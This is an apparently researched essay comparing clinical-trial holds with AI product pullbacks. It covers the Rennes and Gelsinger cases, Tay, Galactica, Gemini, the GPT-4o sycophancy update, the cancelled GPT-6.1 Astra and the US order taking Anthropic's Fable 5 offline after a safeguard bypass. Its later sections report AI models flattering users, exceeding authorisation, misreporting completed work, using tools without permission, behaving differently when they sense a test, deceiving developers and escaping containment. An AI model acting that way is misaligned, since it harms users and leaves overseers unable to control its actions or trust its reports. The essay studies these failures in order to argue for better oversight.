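Bial could probably have prevented more harm by limiting the dose. From the monkey data, researchers could predict that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) shows that in the volunteers 0.25 mg blocked about half of the enzyme's activity and 5 mg blocked nearly all of it. The people who fell ill were therefore taking ten times the dose needed for almost the full effect every day. The extra drug could do little more to FAAH, but it could affect other enzymes. In laboratory tests, BIA 10-2474 began to block some of these at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer.

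The committee's lead author, Bernard Bégaud, said the rules "generally seem to have been respected", according to Medical Xpress. If they were followed, that was an argument for changing them.

After the Rennes trial, the FDA also put trials of other FAAH inhibitors on hold. One of these, a study of a drug for social anxiety, stopped from January to December 2016 (*The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*). US and European regulators eventually concluded that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar injuries (*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*).

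### Jesse Gelsinger: warnings that came before the dose

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial of a gene therapy for the disease. The researchers used an adenovirus as a vector to carry a working copy of the missing gene into the liver. They treated six groups of three or four people and raised the dose with each group, from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*.

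Gelsinger was in the highest-dose group and received about 38 trillion particles through the artery that supplies the liver. Within 24 hours he had a severe immune reaction. His organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion (*Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*).

Another participant received the same dose as Gelsinger and had only a brief rise in interleukin-6, an inflammatory protein. The reason for the difference is still unknown. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes a later experiment in which researchers mixed the vector with blood Gelsinger had given before his treatment and added immune cells, which released very large amounts of interleukin-6. His reaction may therefore have depended on something already in his blood, and the fact that another person had tolerated the same dose was a poor guide to his risk.

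There had been other warnings, including the deaths of two monkeys from liver damage after they received the therapy in earlier tests (*CRISPR Gene Therapy*). After Gelsinger's death, FDA inspectors found that the researchers had failed to report important safety information, including reactions in people they had treated earlier. They had also enrolled ineligible patients, obtained inadequate consent, and changed the study plan before the ethics board approved it, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*.

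Halting the trial before Gelsinger's infusion might have saved him, but FDA could not act on reactions it did not know about. In January 2000, the agency halted all trials at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. This halt addressed how one institution ran its research, while FDA's 2003 halt of retroviral gene therapy trials concerned a type of treatment.

### What changed in the rules

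After the TGN1412 trial, the UK government asked an expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. CORDIS reported that, for trials of this kind, the group advised giving the first dose to one person and then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. The Royal Statistical Society asked sponsors to justify the interval between volunteers in every first-in-human study. It saw no compelling reason to treat people almost simultaneously apart from speed, cost, convenience and more consistent data. One of its suggested designs treats volunteers in pairs, with one on the drug and one on placebo. With six pairs there are five waits, so waiting a day between pairs would add only about five days at each dose.

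European regulators issued their first guideline on the subject in 2007 and revised it after Rennes (Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design*). The current version is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), in effect since February 2018. Its main provisions would have changed both the London and the Rennes trials:

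- **Starting dose.** Healthy volunteers should start below the dose at which the drug is expected to have its intended effect, unless the sponsor has a strong scientific case for more.
- **Maximum exposure.** The sponsor must set a limit in advance, taking account of the point at which the drug fully blocks or activates its target and more of it would bring no further benefit.
- **One person first.** In every group, including those taking repeated doses, one person should normally receive the drug before the rest. Someone on placebo may start at the same time. Staff then review the results before treating anyone else.
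- **Written stopping rules.** In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing must stop immediately if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but non-serious ones. The plan must state whether the stop is temporary or final.
- **Communication.** If a serious reaction occurs, the sponsor should tell investigators and participants before anyone takes the next planned dose.

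At Rennes, the stopping rule would have prevented the additional dose, and the exposure limit would have made 50 mg a day hard to justify. The guideline does not formally cover gene therapies like Gelsinger's, although regulators may apply some of its principles to them.

Dosing one person first is also a limited safeguard. It works best when a drug harms nearly everyone, as TGN1412 did. If a drug harms half the people who take it, the first volunteer will be unaffected half the time. The wait before dosing others must also be longer than the harm takes to appear. The agency leaves its length to the sponsor, who should base it on how the drug acts and how much remains uncertain. A day would have been enough for TGN1412. At Rennes, the first person would have had to take the drug for at least five days before anyone else began. Even several weeks would have been too short for fialuridine,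 a hepatitis drug that caused fatal liver failure.

Releasing an AI model to a small share of users first resembles staggered dosing only if someone observes that group long enough and looks for the right harm. A few days may be enough to discover that a chatbot gives faulty answers, but not that some people come to depend on it over several months. The ratings and usage patterns from OpenAI's small tests of its GPT-4o update, for example, were weak evidence of whether the model's answers were good for people. To protect users the way the European guideline is meant to protect volunteers, a developer would have to decide before release which harms to look for, how long they might take to appear, and what findings would stop the rollout.

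## Four AI releases that companies pulled back, and one they cancelled

Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have each released an AI product and pulled it back, in one case within a day and in another after three weeks. All four had done some testing before release. People outside the company then made the fault obvious, usually by posting examples on social media, and the company pulled the product without being ordered to. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of the company's own test results.

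| Product | Public release | Halt | Time in public use | What the company switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | March 23, 2016 | Within a day | About 16 hours | The whole chatbot |
| Galactica (Meta) | November 15, 2022 | November 17, 2022 | Two days | The public demo |
| Gemini's images of people (Google) | Early February 2024 | February 22, 2024 | About three weeks | Images of people only |
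| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | April 24–25, 2025 | Rollback began April 28 | Three days from full release | The update; an earlier version replaced it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Planned for October 2026 | Announced September 28, 2026 | None | Nothing, as users never had it |

### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24 and released it on Twitter. Tay picked up material from what people wrote to it and would repeat a sentence on request. Some users realized they could make it say almost anything, and within hours it was posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler. Other users shared the posts, journalists reported on them, and Microsoft took Tay offline.

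Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologised two days after Tay's launch. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked despite user studies and stress tests. About 40 million people in China had used a similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, without comparable trouble, but that experience was a poor guide to how Tay would fare on Twitter. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and took it down again after it bombarded its followers with messages.

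Galactica was a language model for science that Meta trained on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other texts. Meta opened a website where anyone could ask it to summarise research or write an encyclopaedia article. Scientists who tried it soon found that it made up references, some credited to real researchers, and wrote confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and nothing in Galactica checked that the papers it cited existed. The website warned users about this, but the model's scholarly style made errors hard to spot for anyone who did not know the subject.

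Meta took the Galactica demo down after two days, though people could still download the model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, remarked sarcastically that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. He had a point, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks later, also invented references, and OpenAI kept it online. The FDA publishes a list of grounds for stopping a trial, but Meta and OpenAI each decided for themselves how serious inventing references was, and they reached opposite conclusions.

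### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures with a separate model, Imagen 2. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted a request for football players, for example, to produce a range of people, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

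On Wednesday, February 21, 2024, social media users began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn the US Founding Fathers as people of colour, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Asking Gemini for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate. Elon Musk joined the critics, and on Thursday morning Google announced that it was pausing the image tool.

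Google took about a day to respond to the outcry, but the feature had already been public for three weeks. Nothing in Google's explanation suggests that the fault with historical figures developed after launch, so users had probably been getting faulty pictures for most of that time. A tester who asked for a picture of the Founding Fathers would have had a good chance of finding the problem in minutes.

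Google turned off only Gemini's images of people and brought them back months later. Gemini could still draw other things and answer questions, and Google's other products were unaffected. Of the four pullbacks, this was the closest to a partial hold. It worked because Google could identify in advance which requests were affected, which is much harder when a fault can turn up in any conversation.

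### How the GPT-4o update got through testing

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts, anger or impulses. In one widely shared example, ChatGPT congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users who ask for advice may not recognise this as a fault, because the answer is pleasant to read and agrees with what they already think.

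The reward signals were the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

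The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the scores or weights, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job tomorrow to start a business that they have not thought through, and the model can give either of two answers:

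| Answer | Primary signal | Expected user rating | Total if ratings count for 0% | Total if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

When ratings carry no weight, training strongly favours the candid answer. When they carry 30% of the weight, it slightly favours the flattering one. The change comes at about 29%, so the model could look fine at 25% and start learning to flatter people at 30%, even though nobody at the company wanted flattery and the primary signal still carried more than two thirds of the weight.

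Real training has many more signals and prompts, which makes such an effect harder to predict. OpenAI often tests small changes separately before combining them. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, and the company initially thought they may have pushed the model into sycophancy only when combined. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

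The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the sets used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, so they were poorly suited to a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI also measured hallucination (the invention of false information) and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress.

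The A/B test had a worse problem, because it relied partly on users' ratings and OpenAI had partly trained the update on the same kind of feedback. If people like flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the test. The test could confirm that the update pleased users, but it was bad at showing whether pleasing them was a good idea.

More participants would not have solved this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode. An A/B test on 1% of them would have had 5 million participants, over 300 times as many as Pfizer's torcetrapib trial. If Pfizer had measured only HDL cholesterol and not deaths, a larger trial would have made the drug look even more convincing. User ratings were OpenAI's equivalent of HDL. The company admitted there that it had focused too much on short-term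 feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Why testers' unease did not stop the update

Only the least formal check revealed a problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the update "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified withholding an update with good scores. It released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

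OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so it would have been an obvious thing to look for. The delay would have made little difference to users, because they already had a working version of the same model. Still, the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Experienced testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that abandoned all of those updates would release very little.

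When FDA lacks the information to judge a trial's risk, the sponsor has to supply it. OpenAI could have treated its testers' doubts similarly, as a question to answer before release, but it treated them as weak evidence of harm. It has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when the numbers look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else.

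### From release to rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and spent the weekend watching how people used it. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI credits both user feedback and its own internal signals, and in its first explanation it thanked everyone who spoke up. Some testers had sensed the fault before release, but their doubts had not stopped the update, and OpenAI decided to act only after the public had used it.

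OpenAI halted the release in two steps. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This could reduce the flattery quickly because it didn't require replacing the model. On Monday, the company began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The first step may have produced most of the improvement, but OpenAI has not published figures on how much each step helped. The company had taken two or three days to recognise the problem, longer than either step took.

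### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before the first user

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. The model was an agent that could use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal* had first reported this earlier that day.

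This time the objections came from OpenAI's own researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing the *Journal*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. It fell short in staying within what the user had authorised and in accurately reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it used outside tools and services for purposes beyond its task without asking permission.

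Each of these faults makes the other more dangerous. If an agent exceeds its instructions and reports this accurately, the user can object and perhaps reverse the damage, but if it hides what it did, the user may keep relying on it.

News outlets disagreed on whether OpenAI had scrapped the model or delayed it. Both accounts were partly right, because the company said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The decision did not stop the release of GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

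For users, the cancellation had the same effect as a clinical hold on a study that has not begun. Nobody had come to rely on the model, so nobody lost anything when OpenAI cancelled it, and there were no past conversations to worry about. The drawback was delay, as it is with most drug holds. The cancellation also hurt OpenAI commercially, since its annual developer conference was the next day and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

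OpenAI's testers had one advantage over scientists who study a drug before its first human trial. An AI developer can test the model it intends to release as many times as it likes, whereas TeGenero had to guess from monkeys how TGN1412 would act in people. But a model may behave differently in tests than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. According to Jackson, it also made unsanctioned attacks in those simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

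This finding also raises doubts about using a predecessor as the standard. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tests, so the institute's result may reflect a different kind of task. But a model that does slightly better than GPT-6 Astra could still be unsafe. Comparing a model with the previous version can show that the new one is worse, as it did here, but it can't show how much risk is acceptable.

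The comparison with a trial stopped before dosing is weaker for people outside OpenAI who never used its products, because an agent under test can do harm if it gets access to the internet, while a drug still in the laboratory cannot affect anyone. Kanchwala reports that since July two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that another had accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system. None of these reports concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, but they show that cancelling a release protects only against the dangers of release. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had better safeguards.

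### Does fast public discovery show that the system works?

One could conclude from the four pullbacks that AI companies need no equivalent of the FDA. Users found the faults, and the companies acted within a day or two of a public outcry, without waiting for a regulator to gather evidence. OpenAI makes part of this argument when it says that its tests will not catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. Some faults probably depend too much on how people use a product for any laboratory to anticipate them.

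These four cases are a biased sample because they became famous for faults that users could see. A racist post or a picture of a Black George Washington fits in a screenshot, and anyone can judge it in seconds. Galactica's invented papers were slightly harder to spot, because someone had to know the field or look for the reference. Sycophancy was harder still, and people may have noticed it only because the update was so extreme. An update that made GPT-4o only a little more flattering might have stayed in use for months and received excellent ratings.

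GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have been much harder for the public to discover. A false report that a task is complete looks exactly like a true one, so a user could expose it only by checking work they had given to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that oversight becomes much harder without an accurate account of what a system has done. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, warned in the same piece that tests of single agents cannot always predict how groups of them will behave. A user who sees only one agent's output would also have trouble spotting faults in a group's behavior.

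Rare faults are also easy to miss, even when they are serious. If a model gives dangerous advice to one in 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users, 5,000 people receive it in a week. Each sees only their own conversation and has no way of knowing about the others. The company could find the pattern in its logs only if it looked for it.

Public pressure is also a poor substitute for an outside decision-maker. Pfizer stopped its torcetrapib trial on the advice of an independent safety board, but in all five AI cases, the company that stood to lose money from a halt decided whether one was necessary. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company, since competitors have strong reasons to release first. Barez also welcomed the cancellation and wanted independent oversight of how companies make these decisions.

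An outside body that relied on the same tests as OpenAI in April 2025 would probably also have approved the GPT-4o update. It would have helped only if it had asked for evidence on sycophancy, or had the power to make the company wait while OpenAI's testers explained what felt wrong.

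## When a government orders an AI model offline

In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to take a new AI model offline. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but by Friday night Anthropic had switched off both versions for every customer in the world. Although the order was based on export law, it is the closest thing AI has had to a clinical hold.

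### From release to shutdown in three days

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers requests its safeguards should block. Most are narrow and unlock one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, outside firms, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that it had also told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

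On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, shared a report with administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A senior official called the company's response reckless in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic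 told the network that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a demand to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

It seems fairly clear that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. Officials say so, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted such requests. It is much less certain that the company refused to repair the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, which someone who wanted the model offline within the hour could easily have heard as a refusal.

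The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Simon Willison, the programmer who had written about the GPT-4o update, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. The halt took a little over four and a half hours, about a fifth of the time OpenAI needed to roll back GPT-4o.

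Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not order it to cut off Americans. The ban took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government appears to have wanted this outcome. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that when Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the exchange.

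### Export law as an off switch

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This one required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have either model. Violations carried civil and criminal penalties. The requirement would apply until Commerce sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

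Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order, however, covered citizens of every country. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to a report that thezvi quotes.

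The order also assumed that using a model from abroad counts as exporting it. When someone in Paris sends a question to a model on an American server, only the answer leaves the United States. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. As Mayer Brown points out, Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department lacked this power.

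The government's case is no stronger for foreigners inside the United States. Showing them controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology or its source code. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's parameters. The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

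The order looks legally weak on these arguments, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Thezvi thought that Anthropic could plausibly have won in court, but that suing would have ended most hope of a settlement.

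R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a fair criticism of trying to sort millions of users by nationality. But the order worked very well as a way to stop a hosted model altogether, because every request has to pass through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control.

### How the order compares with a clinical hold

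| | FDA clinical hold | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Unreasonable and significant risk to subjects, or another published ground | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; interim control of an emerging technology |
| Notice | FDA tries to settle the problem first, unless the danger is immediate and serious | Hours of talks, according to officials; a 90-minute deadline, according to Anthropic |
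| Written reasons | Brief explanation at once, full letter within 30 days | Legal grounds, but no specific evidence |
| Scope | Can be limited to one study, dose or investigator | Both models, all foreign persons, worldwide |
| Appeal | Request to FDA, then the courts | Licence application or negotiation; very limited court review |
| People already using it | May continue if FDA permits it for their safety | No exception at first |

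The two legal standards are about equally vague, but FDA's at least fits the problem it is meant to address. If a drug looks dangerous to the people taking it, FDA stops them from taking it. The Commerce regulation concerns foreign military intelligence, but the bypass would have been just as useful to a criminal in the United States, and the letter, read literally, let such a person keep using Fable 5. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

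Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for the factual basis of that finding. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked who had tested the models, whether the department had held others to the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. A sponsor whose trial is on hold can find answers to most of the equivalent questions in FDA's regulations.

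The lack of written detail was less unusual than it may seem. The order lasted 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, and FDA can take 30 to send the sponsor of a halted drug trial its full explanation. But FDA gives the sponsor a brief reason at once and later a list of things to fix, whereas Anthropic had to work out the government's concern from phone calls and a copy of what it believed was the Amazon report. Sacks said on X that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the bypass, but his post did not commit the Commerce Department to doing so.

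The order also needed approval from fewer agencies than an ordinary export licence does. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve this kind of letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce office that tests models before release. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers came to think more highly of the safeguards than the order implied, although strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

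FDA would probably have considered a partial hold. The Amazon report concerned a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to partners Anthropic had chosen. Thezvi therefore sees no reason to have included Mythos 5, which companies were using to find and fix their own security flaws. The best argument for including it is that vetted access had already failed once, in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to get into an earlier restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. But that was two months before the order, and the government had still let the June release go ahead.

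The weakest protection was the right of appeal. A sponsor can sue FDA under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, and Regenxbio's suit may have helped end its hold. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from that kind of review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that case is harder to make.

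Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Subjects in a halted drug trial may get permission to continue treatment, but Fable 5's users had no comparable option. They could switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which remained on sale. Switching was harder for companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some companies might be using Fable 5 without realising, because their tools adopted the latest model automatically.

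### Did the halt remove any risk?

The main objection to the order is that anyone who wanted what the Amazon report showed could get it from other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the one piece of exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have done the same work the next morning with a model that was still available.

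Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others shared it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the report and said the government's response was far out of line with its contents. The researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, and she considered the model's help ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had given her the report, so the choice of reviewer was not neutral. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, though few of them can have seen the report.

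Drug regulators rarely face this objection, because subjects in a trial that FDA stops usually cannot get an equally risky experimental drug elsewhere. The benefit of halting an AI model depends on what other models are available, including open-weight models that no order can recall. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none matched Mythos. That may well have been true of the models' full capabilities, but the report did not show the full capabilities of Fable 5.

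This weakness in the evidence also limits Anthropic's defence. Every model finds easy flaws, so they are a poor test of an exceptional one. The report's examples could not show that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, and Anthropic's comparison, which used the same examples, could not rule it out. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. Thezvi makes the same point by comparing the bypass to a bear's escape from its cage, which is a problem even if the bear eats only two flowers.

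Thezvi does not think the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and proposes a way to check. Testers could take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, then see whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 got further than someone using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If not, the bypass added nothing that mattered. This test would have been much more informative than arguing over what to call the bypass, and a government laboratory with access to the models could probably have run it within days.

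### Acting before the facts are in

Officials did not have days to decide that Friday, or at least believed they did not. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice in that position, since the government can stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. The FDA follows a similar principle when it puts a trial on hold for lack of information.

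The argument depends on an asymmetry. Anthropic can switch a model back on, but nobody can take back the records stolen in a break-in or the answers that a foreign laboratory has already collected for distillation. Suppose the bypass has a probability *p* of giving attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. If it does, it causes harm *H* for each day the model stays up, while a halt costs *C* per day. A halt is worthwhile as long as:

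*p* × *H* > *C*

If a day of attacks would do 50 times as much harm as a day without the model, a 2% chance of attacks is enough to justify taking the model offline. Officials who had just heard from six companies could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

But *p* should change as evidence comes in. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and outsiders could have checked that claim over the weekend. The case for acting first is therefore much stronger for a halt of two or three days than for one of 18 days.

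*C* may also have been larger than it looked. Defenders lost Mythos 5 when many expected attackers to get similar tools soon. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, describes a slower harm, in which buyers who cannot rely on American technology look for alternatives and other countries start to build them. Reinsch is just as doubtful about lax controls and about companies' confidence that they can always find a permanent technical fix.

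Thezvi, who found the government's technical case absurd, still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. The government needs to be able to demand this in an emergency, and it deserves some deference when it says there is one. Moderna did roughly this when it chose to pause work on its norovirus vaccine. A voluntary pause would have let Anthropic keep Mythos 5 running for its partners and its own staff, and might have avoided the order. But if a company pulls a product whenever an official asks, without seeing any evidence, every rival has a reason to prompt such requests.

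### Which powers bind, and which rest on consent

The United States still has no law written for halting an AI model, so the government uses the export letter, which is binding but legally untested. When Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

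Testing under Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the directive, is voluntary. The testing process did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out, since agencies had until the end of July to set it up. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as still unpublished and as a de facto licensing system. Kessler's testimony supports that description. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Since June, then, the voluntary arrangement has had a binding power behind it, and developers cannot know in advance what would cause the government to use that power.

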